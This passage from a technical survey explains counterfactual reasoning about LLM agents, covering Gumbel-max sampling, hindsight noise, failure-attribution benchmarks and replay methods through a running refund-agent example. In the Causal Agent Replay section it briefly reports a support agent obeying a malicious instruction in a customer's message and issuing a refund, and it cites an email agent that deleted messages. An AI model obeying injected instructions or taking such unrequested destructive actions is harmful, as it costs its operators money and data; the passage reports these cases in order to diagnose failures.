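Lorberbom and colleagues prove the general formula. If the probabilities are $p$ in one case and $q$ in the other, Gumbel-max sampling with shared noise picks option $i$ both times with probability

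$$\frac{1}{\sum_j r_j},$$

where $r_j$ is the larger of the two ratios $p_j/p_i$ and $q_j/q_i$. When $i$ is escalation, $r_j$ is 2.5 for denial, 2.5 for approval and 1 for escalation itself, which again gives 1/6.

### What stability rules out

Oberst and Sontag proposed Gumbel-max as a model of cause and effect because it has a property they call counterfactual stability. If the outcome was $i$, then the outcome under the changed conditions can't be $j$ unless $j$'s probability grew by a larger factor than $i$'s. In symbols, $j$ is impossible whenever

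$$\frac{q_i}{p_i} \geq \frac{q_j}{p_j}.$$

A sampler that uses a single random number can violate this. In Oberst and Sontag's example, four outcomes have probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and an intervention changes these to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If the sampler divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the outcomes in numerical order, any random number that originally gave outcome 2 gives outcome 3 after the intervention, even though outcome 3 has become less likely and the probability of outcome 2 hasn't changed.

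In the refund case, the current policy multiplies the probability of denial by 0.6 and of approval by about 1.67, and leaves the probability of escalation unchanged. Stability therefore rules out denial for a run that escalated, and allows approval without requiring it. Both one-number samplers satisfy stability for these two policies, but one makes approval certain and the other makes it impossible, so stability alone doesn't constrain the answer to the customer's question. It would determine the answer if there were only two possible outcomes.

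*Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models* (2022) recommends finding the range of answers that stable models allow, instead of choosing one model. For the customer's refund, that range runs from 0 to 1. The paper also warns that stability needs to be supplemented with knowledge of the subject. In its medical example, a treatment is known never to leave a patient worse off, yet stability still permits a bad outcome.

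*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives a second argument for Gumbel-max. In the 1920s the psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled choice by giving each option a fixed score plus its own random disturbance and selecting the option with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent and follow the same distribution, and there are more than two options, only Gumbel noise reproduces the softmax probabilities. This makes Gumbel-max the only candidate within Thurstone's model, but Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that they adopt the model largely because of precedent.

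We might instead want the sampler that changes the fewest outcomes, which isn't always Gumbel-max. With shared noise, Gumbel-max gives the refund agent the same action under both policies in about 77% of cases, whereas the order deny, approve, escalate gives 80%, the maximum for any coupling. Lorberbom and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, no sampler achieves the maximum for every pair of distributions. They suggest training a sampler for the comparisons the user cares about. This is a sensible way to make estimates more precise, but it can't show what happened in a past run.

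### What the seed and the sampler settle

These arguments about which sampler to assume come from fields such as medicine, where nobody can look up how outcomes are generated. A language model's sampler is code that someone wrote, so it can be looked up. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, implements Gumbel-max. The shop's answer therefore depends on how much the shop has logged.

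| What the shop knows, besides the probabilities | Chance that the escalated request would have been approved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| The sampler was Gumbel-max | 1/6 |
| The sampler was Gumbel-max, and its random numbers | 0 or 1 |

The seed alone may not be enough to recover those random numbers. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, note that if someone changes a word in a reply and asks the model to continue from there, the same seed restarts the sequence, so the model uses the first draw for a later position. The faulty snapshots of AgentCE-Bench had the same problem. Chatzi and colleagues avoid it by storing the random number generator's state at every token, which takes far less space than storing a noise value for every word in the vocabulary.

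With the sampler and the random numbers, the shop can give a definite answer that is correct for its program. But the answer may depend on an arbitrary detail, such as the order of the actions in a list. Reordering the list could reverse the answer for a particular customer without changing how often any customer gets a refund. This is a good reason not to base compensation on the answer, since two customers with identical requests could be treated differently because of a programming choice unrelated to either of them.

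Chatzi and colleagues note that stability is no longer guaranteed with top-k or top-p sampling, which removes unlikely tokens before the draw. A removed token's noise value played no part in the original draw, so it may be large enough for that token to be selected if the changed prompt makes it eligible.

### Hindsight sampling

If the log contains the text but not the noise, an investigator can draw noise values that would have produced the text. Ravfogel and colleagues call this hindsight Gumbel sampling. It carries out the first of Pearl's three steps, inferring the background conditions from what happened. In terms of the race, it works as follows:

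1. Draw a finishing time for the winner. Its average is 1 whichever option won, because the winning total is independent of the winner's identity, a property that *TACC* (2026) also uses.
2. For every other option, draw a finishing time later than the winner's.
3. Multiply each finishing time by the option's original probability to get its waiting time, then rerun the race with the new probabilities.

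Applied to the refund, this gives the same answer as before. If escalation finished at time $t$, approval's waiting time must have been more than $0.3t$. Approval wins under the current policy if its waiting time is less than $0.5t$. The chance of this is $1 - \exp(-0.2t)$, and averaging over the possible values of $t$ gives

$$\int_0^\infty \exp(-t)\,\bigl(1 - \exp(-0.2t)\bigr)\,dt = 1 - \frac{1}{1.2} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

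Oberst and Sontag also describe a slower method, which is to draw noise at random and discard every draw that doesn't reproduce the escalation. About one draw in five would reproduce it.

Both methods produce a plausible set of noise values but do not recover the ones the run actually used, so another attempt may lead to a different counterfactual. An investigator who presents one alternative text as what the model would have written is therefore reporting a single draw from a range of possibilities.

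The result also depends on having the right probabilities. Oberst and Sontag tested their method on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They trained a treatment policy on a model of the patients that left out blood sugar and diabetes. In about 10% of the cases, the patient had died but the model's counterfactuals mostly showed survival under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. The new policy was worse than the original treatment, so the counterfactuals were wrong about the patients, but they were useful for choosing which records a doctor should check.

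### Experiments with rewritten text

Ravfogel and colleagues were the first to apply hindsight sampling to language models. They changed the model instead of the prompt and asked how a given sentence would have read if the changed model had produced it. Their changes to GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B included editing a single fact, steering the hidden states towards a behaviour, and training the model to follow instructions. For each change, they used the original model to continue 500 openings from Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens, then generated a counterfactual for each continuation.

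Most of these sentences had nothing to do with the intended change, so a precise edit should have left them alone. If the model doesn't change, hindsight noise reproduces the original text exactly. Edits to single facts came closest to leaving the text unchanged, but still altered about 10% to 15% of it by edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. After instruction training, a sentence about an Egyptian weightlifter became one about an Egyptian squash player.

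Another test used 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris and a version of GPT2-XL edited to place it in Rome. Only 54.6% of the counterfactuals mentioned Rome, and the others still mentioned Paris. Some counterfactuals changed more than the location. One moved the museum's founding from 1308 to 1108 and made its founder a pope. The edit had side effects, but the amount of text that changed also depends on the assumption of Gumbel-max noise.

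Chatzi and colleagues, working independently, changed words in the output and reused the stored noise. In their main example, Llama 3 8B-Instruct told a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a treasure island but has lost everyone she loved by the end. They renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and let the model continue. The story diverged after a few words when they used fresh noise. With the stored noise, the next sentence and the start of the one after it were identical, but Maeve ended up reunited with her lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words.

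They then replaced random words in replies to 2,000 questions, using two models. On average, the new text was closer to the original with shared noise than with fresh noise. A sampler that used one random number per token also kept the text closer than fresh noise did, but not as close as Gumbel-max. We would expect this from a method that favours the original token. The result doesn't show that Gumbel-max gives the true counterfactual, since there was no independent record of what the model would have written.

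McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, applied hindsight sampling to text written by students rather than by a language model. They wanted to show each student an improved version of their work that still resembled the original. Their system infers the noise that would have led a language model to produce the student's text, then generates a new version aimed at a higher or lower score. A setting called $\beta$ multiplies the noise, and larger values keep the new text closer to the original.

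The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on summaries by school students and essays by university students learning English. The table compares their trained model with and without the inferred noise. Similarity runs from 0 to 1. Validity measures how closely the new texts' scores match the intended scores, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| | Summaries: similarity | Summaries: validity | Essays: similarity | Essays: validity |
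|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without inferred noise | 0.324 | 0.688 | 0.224 | 0.608 |
| With inferred noise | 0.391 | 0.668 | 0.477 | 0.404 |

The noise made the new summaries somewhat more similar with little loss of validity, but it made the essays more similar at the expense of much of their validity. Four teachers also compared the system's summaries with those from a model that was only told to make minimal edits. They found the system's version more similar in 64 comparisons and the other version more similar in 39, with 97 ties. They saw no significant difference in usefulness.

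McNichols and colleagues say that their counterfactuals are for a stand-in model, not for the students, who plan and revise instead of drawing one word after another. Their $\beta$ values of 0.1 and 0.05 take the method further from a true counterfactual. With $\beta = 1$, replaying the noise with the original prompt would return the student's own text, but with $\beta = 0.1$ it generally would not. The results support using inferred noise to control similarity, which is different from reconstructing a past decision.

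An agent's surroundings can be random too. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a system that manages a communications network and answers questions about what would have happened if the user had asked for something else. A small neural network, trained on simulated examples, infers the environment's hidden noise from the agent's action and the observation that followed. The inference is only as good as the simulator, and the method adds another set of assumptions to those about the model's sampler.

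### When the texts no longer line up

In text generation, each Gumbel noise value belongs to a particular token at a particular position. Suppose the agent originally wrote "The request is late, so I will escalate it", and with the current policy it writes "The request is not late, so I will approve it". The added "not" moves the later shared words one position along. The noise value that helped select "so" in the first sentence now applies at the comma's position, and the new "so" gets an unrelated value, much as it would with fresh noise.

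de Mijolla, Saddiq and Moore (2025), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, developed a remedy while looking for ways to make a model's replies to reworded questions more consistent. After each token, their method keeps the noise values of all the tokens that lost, rescales them so that the next draw still has the right probabilities, and replaces only the winner's value. A word that nearly won at one position is then more likely to appear soon afterwards, even if the two texts are out of step. This made replies to reworded questions more similar for all four models they tested. But it is yet another sampler with the same probabilities and different counterfactuals. If the shop's agent didn't use it on day 28, it can't show what that agent would have written.

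Matching noise by position solves only part of the problem. Once the agent has called a different tool or begun a different argument, the twentieth token of its next message has a different role, and there's no reason to reuse the noise from the original twentieth token. If the new text is longer than the original, no noise is left to reuse for the extra tokens, and both Ravfogel and colleagues and McNichols and colleagues draw fresh values. A program with stored noise will still produce one definite text, but the further that text departs from the original, the less the shared noise connects it to the original run.

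### Averages that don't depend on the sampler

Some questions have the same answer whichever sampler we assume. The current policy raises the approval rate by 20 percentage points with either order of ranges, with Gumbel-max and with fresh noise. Shared noise can still help to measure such an average. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared language models on standard tests, they needed up to 75% fewer samples if they gave both models the same noise, because less of the difference between the models' scores came from chance. The benefit was greatest for similar models and disappeared for very different ones.

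Measures that compare pairs of runs can change when models share noise. One such measure is the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers one model's reply to another's. Corvelo Benz and colleagues constructed an example with three models and two questions in which the model that ranks last with fresh noise ranks first with shared noise. In their experiments, Llama 3.1 8B and a version compressed to 8 bits tied for first place with fresh noise, but the uncompressed model came out ahead with shared noise. They suggest that the usual rankings may partly reflect chance. But people who compare two chatbots normally see replies drawn independently, so the fresh-noise win rates describe what they would see.

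The shop can decide whether to remove the outdated policy from the distributional answer alone, which is also the better answer when the provider hides its sampler or the new run soon diverges from the original. The shop could tell the customer that, before the agent chose, the outdated policy had reduced the chance of approval from 50% to 30%, but it couldn't conclude from those figures alone that this customer would otherwise have received the refund.

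## Finding the step that made the difference

The refund agent ran one search, looked up one order and made one decision, so the shop has few places to look for the fault. Other agents fail after dozens or hundreds of steps, and developers have to find where they went wrong before repairing them. Researchers use the term "failure attribution" for identifying the step or component responsible for a failed run.

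The usual criterion is counterfactual. Suppose we keep a failed run as it was up to step $t$, replace the agent's action at that step with a correct one, and let the agent carry on. If it now succeeds, step $t$ was a decisive error. The step to name is the earliest decisive error:

$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tilde{\tau}_t) = 1\}$$

Here $\tilde{\tau}_t$ is the run with step $t$ corrected, and $Z$ is 1 for a run that succeeds and 0 for one that fails.

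The criterion describes an experiment that many attribution methods don't run. Instead, a judge, usually a language model, reads the finished transcript and estimates which correction would have worked. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object that a label assigned this way can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it.

### Reading the transcript

Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each labelled with a decisive step. Automatically generated teams produced 126 of the runs, and hand-crafted teams produced 58. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), the benchmark's creators reported that judges found the right step in 25.5% of the runs by automatically generated teams and 8.8% of those by hand-crafted teams. *DoVer* (2025) reports that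 accuracy stayed around 20% even with GPT-5, numbered log steps and improved instructions.

The original mistake can be hard to find because it may look harmless while its consequences look terrible. In one Who&When run, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant web page, and spends the later steps trying to recover. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this downstream contamination. Their method gives each step an error score, then passes some of that score back to the earlier steps that a language model attends to when reading that step. Using a model with 9 billion parameters, they found the labelled step in 47.6% of the automatically generated runs and 34.5% of the hand-crafted ones. The next best method they tried with the same model found it in 39.7% and 21.8%.

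Human labels are expensive and open to dispute, so *Who&When Pro* uses failures whose origin is already known. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, injects one error, and lets the agent continue, which produced 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on both benchmarks, using only the text runs from *Who&When Pro*. Its results in the table below show how often each method named the labelled step. A step-by-step judge reads the run up to each step in turn and decides whether the decisive error has occurred.

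| Method | Who&When, generated teams | Who&When, hand-crafted teams | *Who&When Pro*, text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 16.4% | 5.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole run at once | 27.4% | 18.4% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% | 63.6% |
| ReCast, a network trained on another model's hidden states | 45.4% | 33.3% | 91.4% |

### High scores without a diagnosis

A method can score well on such a benchmark without working out what went wrong. Naagarajan and Streif collected failed runs from τ-bench, the customer service test, and tried a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run. On three sets of runs, the rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, and it beat every other method they tried there.

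This happened because of how they had labelled the runs. In most of the failures, the agent gave up while the goal was still within reach, often by handing the customer to a human. No step had put the goal out of reach, so by convention they labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually the last step. The refund agent's escalation would get the same label, even if the 14-day policy led to it.

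The researchers replayed 596 failures to see how many had a real decisive step, meaning the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 (11.1%) had one. On failures of this kind, the last-step rule did little better than chance. It also does badly on benchmarks with other labels, scoring 12% on the hand-crafted part of Who&When, so the high figures shouldn't be taken as typical of attribution benchmarks.

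A judge can also score poorly because it defines the decisive step differently. Mistral-Small-24B scored 41% on one τ-bench set and 5% on another. When Naagarajan and Streif told it to count the step where the agent gave up as decisive, its scores rose to 85% and 31%.

Injected errors create another shortcut. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that scores each step by the words in its reasoning and never compares one step with another. In one run of ALFAgent, a system that plays text games, the agent declares a book ready to be placed although an earlier step shows that the book isn't there. Recognising this mistake should require reading both steps. The classifier still found the injected error in all 311 ALFAgent runs, giving its largest weights to common words such as "already", "so" and "now". GPT-4.1 read the whole runs and found the error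 in 58.8% of them.

The classifier also found 95.2% of the errors in 3,276 runs of the smolagents system, which make up more than half of the text runs in *Who&When Pro*. A method trained on that benchmark could therefore score very well by learning how injected errors are worded. ReCast scored 91.4% after training on other runs from the same benchmark, but much lower on Who&When, for which Jin and colleagues trained it on separate data. Wording may explain only part of the difference, because Xu and Gao didn't test ReCast and random guessing also scores lower on Who&When.

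The researchers did show that training can teach a judge to look for where the recorded reasoning stops instead of identifying the error itself. In 310 of the 311 ALFAgent runs, the agent's recorded reasoning stops at the injected error because the software recorded none after that point. Judges trained on these runs scored 99.7% to 100%. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps and left the error unchanged, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the untrained judges' scores fell by at most 9.

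Developers mostly need to explain natural failures rather than deliberately injected ones. On AFTraj, a benchmark that contains both kinds, a classifier reading one turn at a time found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the injected errors and 54.5% of the natural ones.

### Redrawing one decision at a time

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, carries out the experiment instead of asking a judge to imagine it. The method treats a run as a structural causal model, the kind of model that Pearl's three steps use, and writes it as

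$$\tau = [s_0, (a_1, o_1), (a_2, o_2), \ldots, (a_n, o_n), y].$$

The agent draws each action $a_k$ from the model's probabilities in the state $s_k$, which contains its instructions, tools and message history. The tool then returns a result $o_k$, and $y$ is a score for the final outcome. An investigator can force a particular action, replace a tool result, edit the history or switch to another model. They can also redraw an action from the same model in the same state, which is the basis of the attribution method:

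1. Keep every step before step $k$ as it was.
2. Redraw the action at step $k$ and let the agent continue to the end.
3. Repeat this many times and count how often the run ends badly.
4. Compare that rate with the original outcome and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.
5. Do the same for the other steps.

Redrawing a step also redraws everything after it, which can make an irrelevant step look important. Suppose the refund agent words its search slightly differently each time, and half of these searches find the current policy while the other half find the outdated one. As in the earlier invented example, the agent approves 30% of requests after reading the outdated policy and 50% after reading the current one. Redrawing from the search onwards then gives a refund in 40% of runs, the average of the two rates.

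| Redrawn from | Chance of a refund | Shift from the original run | Share due to this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search | 40% | 40 points | 10 points |
| The order lookup | 30% | 30 points | 0 points |
| The decision to escalate | 30% | 30 points | 30 points |

The lookup returns the same purchase date every time, so redrawing it can't itself change the outcome. The 30-point shift for this step appears only because the agent then decides again whether to escalate. The last column removes this effect by subtracting the next step's shift.

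Shah addresses this problem with a rule called the point of commitment, which picks the latest step whose shift is clearly different from zero. Redrawing the agent's decisions after that step no longer turns the failed run into a success. In the refund case, the rule picks the escalation, which was the agent's last chance to approve the request. But if the agent had approved it after reading the 14-day policy, it would have been right only by luck, because it would have disregarded the policy.

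The shop has more control over the document store, but resampling the agent's decisions leaves the store unchanged. The shop would learn more by replacing the search result with its current policy and running the agent from that point many times.

### Splitting the credit

Sometimes a run fails only because two steps both went wrong. Suppose that each step independently goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent redraws it, and that both went wrong in the original run. The run then fails 9% of the time if the agent redraws both steps, and 30% of the time if it redraws only one and the other stays wrong.

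Measuring each step's effect separately counts the same improvement twice. Redrawing from the first step also redraws the second, so the failure rate falls from 100% to 9%, a drop of 91 percentage points. Redrawing from the second step lowers it from 100% to 30%, a drop of 70 points. These drops add up to 161 points, although the failure rate can't fall by more than 100.

Shah therefore also calculates Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Let $v(S)$ be the chance of failure when the steps in $S$ keep their original actions and the agent redraws the rest. The credit for the first step is the average of what it adds without the second step and with it:

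$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Bigl[\bigl(v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr) + \bigl(v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\bigr)\Bigr]$$

In the example, this is $\frac{1}{2}[(0.30 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.30)] = 0.455$. The second step gets the same value, and the two add up to 0.91, the full difference between redrawing both steps and redrawing neither. A run with many steps has too many combinations to try, so the method samples random orders of steps.

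Shah tested the software on two small artificial models in which the right answer was known. One had three steps, and the method correctly identified the middle one as decisive. The other failed only if two steps both went wrong. The method gave those steps credits of 0.44 and 0.45 and gave a third step approximately 0. The total was 0.909, compared with a correct value of 0.91.

These tests show that the calculations are right when the model of the run is right. They provide no evidence that the method is accurate on real agents, whose steps are longer, more numerous and dependent on one another. In one demonstration, a support agent obeyed a malicious instruction in a customer's message and issued a refund. The method identified the agent's decision to issue the refund, rather than the tool call that carried it out, as the step that made the difference. That seems sensible, but the demonstration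 did not test accuracy. The demonstrations also used simulated tools, because the method doesn't handle real tools with side effects.

### Measuring a repair against a placebo

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, ask whether a language model can find a single action that would have rescued a failed run. Their agents work in OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online shop, where they handle late deliveries, product recalls and damaged stock. The tasks contain traps much like the shop's, including an outdated policy stored alongside the current one. The benchmark scores each diagnosis as follows:

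1. The diagnosing model reads the entire run, is told that it failed, and chooses one step and one replacement action.
2. The software restores the state before that step by executing all the earlier actions again. It checks that every tool result matches the record byte for byte.
3. It executes the replacement action, and the original agent continues alone. It does this five times.
4. It restores the same state and executes the agent's original action instead, again with five fresh continuations. This is the placebo.

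The score is the difference between the two success rates:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \left(\frac{R}{5} - \frac{P}{5}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the number of continuations that succeed after the replacement action, $P$ is the number that succeed after the original one, and the result is in percentage points. A program, not a model, determines success by comparing the final state with the correct one, to the cent for refunds. The diagnoser can't send the agent advice because the software discards or shortens free text in the replacement action.

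OpsWorld draws no random numbers, so its restored states can't diverge the way the AgentCE-Bench snapshots did. Each diagnosis still needs several continuations because the agents sample their actions.

The placebo matters because agents often succeed on a second attempt. When the researchers restarted runs at a random step with the agent's original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. A model that picked steps at random scored −0.6 points against the placebo, effectively zero, but would otherwise have seemed to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

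To limit this kind of recovery, Canale and Soulis chose failures that were hard to escape by chance. An agent had to fail a task in at least two of three attempts. They then replayed its original action at the first irreversible step and kept the failure only if at most one of five continuations succeeded. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each.

They tested 13 models. Grok 4.7, from xAI, had the best score at +51.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 40 to 63, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest at +32.3. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. Haiku scored +47.4 at its highest setting, which would have put it fourth. The results therefore show that current models can repair about half of such failures, but they don't establish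 which model is best at it.

GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, did worse when it always had to choose the last step, scoring +28.1 compared with +45.2 when it could choose any step.

One of the 62 failures shows how much the choice of action matters. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and tell them by email. It failed because the email was missing or incomplete. The 13 models proposed these repairs:

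| Replacement | Models | Successes with the replacement | Successes with the original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different email at step 43 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Send a different email at step 43 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up another order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Refund a different amount at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

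The last repair, which changed the refund, made things worse. The agent recovered by itself in three of the five continuations from step 42, but it never recovered after the changed refund, which it could not reverse.

### Explaining a failure and preventing one

Canale and Soulis also tested whether a model that can diagnose a failure afterwards can prevent it. They showed a supervising model a recorded run as it unfolded, including each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, before the agent took it. The supervisor could replace one of these actions during the run. It wasn't told how the run would end, and the researchers mixed 25 successful runs with the 62 failures to test whether it would interfere unnecessarily. They scored its interventions against a placebo, as before, and deducted 5 points for each.

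GPT-6.1 Sol had been among the best at diagnosis after the fact, but it came last of the five supervisors, with a net score of +18.1. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored +29.1, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with downloadable weights, scored +27.5. On the 62 failures alone, and without the deductions, GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from +45.2 after the fact to +30.6 during the run. The researchers found no significant change for the other three models they tested in both roles.

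GPT-6.1 Sol tended to intervene early and make the agent read an extra document. Such interventions accounted for 81% of its replacements on failing runs, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. After reading the document, the agent still had to make the decision itself and could repeat its mistake. When GPT-6.1 Sol had access to the whole run and the fact that it had failed, it usually placed its repair closer to the mistake.

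A model that writes convincing reports on the shop's failures last month may therefore be a poor choice for stopping the next one. The evidence comes from one model in one simulated environment, so the shop would need to test its own candidates in both roles.

### Four ways to edit a history

A developer might also suspect that an agent failed because of something in its history, such as an early error that it kept building on. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose restoring the agent and its environment to a point mid-run, changing only the history the agent sees, and letting it continue. They name four kinds of change, shown in the table for the refund case.

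| Edit | Refund case | A related result |
|---|---|---|
| Healed history, which repairs errors or substitutes a correct history | Change the 14-day limit in the context to 30 days | Repeating a lost instruction cut the number of sessions in which an email agent deleted messages from 30 to 13 in 100 |
| Provenance swap, which attributes the same text to another source | Move "the limit is 14 days" from the agent's notes to a tool result | Models corrected wrong claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims weren't in their own reasoning |
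| Placebo history, which has the same length but neutral or idealised content | Replace the policy with equally long text about something else | Invented records of cooperation raised one model's cooperation in a repeated game from 6.9% to 97.4% |
| Counterfactual injection, which adds an error, an old value or a summary | Put the 14-day policy into a run that ended in a refund | Injected errors turned successful runs into the 12,326 failures of *Who&When Pro* |

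The email result comes from the context compaction experiment described earlier, which didn't restart its agents from a single restored state. Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues ran the provenance experiment on single claims in mathematics and logic problems, and Jiayuan Liu and colleagues ran the cooperation experiment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that none of the earlier studies they reviewed reported a replay certificate, so we don't know how closely any restored states matched the originals.

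Healing a history also does not change the agent's environment. Suppose the refund agent read the 14-day policy and then marked the order as "outside refund period" in the database. The shop later restores the agent to that point and corrects the policy in its context, but leaves the mark in the database. If the agent looks up the order again, it will find the mark and may still refuse the refund.

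Let $h$ and $s$ be the original history and surroundings, and $h'$ and $s'$ what they would have been without the error. An experiment that heals only the history measures

$$E[Y \mid h', s] - E[Y \mid h, s],$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the customer gets a refund. This is the effect of what the agent is shown, given a world in which the damage has already happened. The full effect of the error is

$$E[Y \mid h', s'] - E[Y \mid h, s].$$

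In a hypothetical case, the agent might approve 30% of requests with the original history and the mark, 35% with a corrected history and the mark, and 50% with neither the error nor the mark. The shop would measure an effect of 5 percentage points, although the error had lowered the approval rate by 20. To find the full effect, the shop has to restart the run before the error or correct the history and the database together.

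An agent's mistakes can do a lot of damage to its surroundings. ChainSWE, a benchmark that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, gives coding agents a series of bugs to fix in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each task started from a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier repairs. Editing the transcript would have left the faulty code in place.

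### When the criterion picks the wrong step

Under the usual criterion, a single step must be decisive, but a run may have failed for two reasons that were each sufficient. In the earlier example, the agent escalated the refund because it treated the request as late, but a rule about large refunds would have required escalation anyway. The refund would still be escalated if the shop corrected only the policy or removed only the rule. No step therefore counts as decisive, even though the run contains two faults.

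An investigator can avoid this by holding fixed the fact that the large-refund rule never came into play, as with Suzy's and Billy's rocks. Shapley values can also help. Suppose either of two mistakes is enough to cause a failure, both occurred, and each has a 30% chance of happening again. The run then fails 51% of the time if the agent redraws both steps and 100% if it redraws only one. Each step gets a credit of $\frac{1}{2}[(1 - 0.51) + (1 - 1)] = 0.245$, even though correcting only one of them would not prevent the failure.

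*ReplayRCA* has the same limit because it allows only one replacement. Of the 62 failures, 5 were not repaired by any model. In the 13 failures where the final state was wrong in at least three ways, the average score was +13.4, compared with about +43 across all 62. A low score can therefore mean that replacing one action wasn't enough, even if the diagnosis was correct but incomplete.

The opposite problem occurs when several repairs work. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy at step 5 or changing the amount at step 40 could fix the run. Choosing the earlier step is a convention, and a benchmark with one label per run will mark the other answer wrong. *DoVer* notes a similar problem in Who&When, where a log may contain several attempts with different strategies, and more than one can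 reasonably count as the failure.

Investigators who follow the convention of choosing the earliest step must still judge first which steps were mistakes. Suppose the refund agent had begun by greeting the customer. Replacing the greeting with "open the current policy" would make a refund more likely, and no step comes earlier, so investigators would have to choose the greeting even though it was not an error. If they may replace any action with any other, they will often choose the first step of a run because it leaves the most time to do something useful.

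A model can also find a repair without knowing what went wrong. About half of the failures in *ReplayRCA* involved images, such as photographed forms and delivery slips. Two of the 13 models could read only text, yet they scored +42.4 and +39.4 on these failures, close to the average of +39.3. In 17 of the 33 cases, the agent had never opened an image, so a diagnoser that couldn't see images could still help by getting the agent to open one.

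Suppose the shop applies the *ReplayRCA* score to its own failure. If a diagnoser replaces the escalation with a refund, the customer gets the money every time, compared with never under the placebo, so the score is +100. If it instead makes the agent open the current policy at the search step, approvals rise from 30% to 50%, so the score is +20. The first repair is much better for this customer, but only the second shows the shop that it needs to remove the outdated policy from its document store to keep the agent from being misled again.

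A lucky recovery could also mislead the shop. If it restarted the agent five times after the search, with the outdated policy still in its context, the chance of at least one refund would be $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%. A developer who had made an irrelevant change before those runs might conclude that it had worked. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 50% at the usual 5% significance level, the shop would need about 90 runs with the change and 90 without it. *ReplayRCA* uses five of each, which is enough to compare models across 62 failures but too few to establish what caused the shop's failure.

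## Explanations computed from inputs, internals and simulations

To find out which repair would have fixed its refund run, the shop has to restart the agent many times. Other methods explain a decision without replaying the run. They feed the model altered inputs, examine its internals, or query its code or a simulator. Researchers call these explanations post hoc because they are produced after the decision. An explanation is faithful if it identifies what actually produced the output, and even a convincing explanation may be unfaithful.

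### Dividing the credit among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each part of an input a number for its influence on the output. A feature might be an applicant's income or a word in an email. Lundberg and Lee introduced the best-known method, SHAP, in 2017. It calculates Shapley values, as Shah did for an agent's steps, but divides the credit among features instead. For feature $i$ out of $n$,

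$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have values from a reference input. The fraction gives equal weight to every order of switching the features from their reference values to their actual values.

Suppose the customer's purchase was large. As before, the agent approves 30% of such requests after reading the outdated policy and 50% after reading the current one. For small purchases, suppose the rates are 40% and 90%.

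| Policy | Purchase | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Small | 90% (reference) |
| Outdated | Small | 40% |
| Current | Large | 50% |
| Outdated | Large | 30% (day 28) |

Switching to the outdated policy lowers the chance by 50 points if it comes first and by 20 if it comes after the switch to the large purchase. The policy's Shapley value is the average, −35 points. Switching to the large purchase lowers the chance by 40 points if it comes first and by 10 if it comes second, so its value is −25 points. The two values add up to the whole drop from 90% to 30%.

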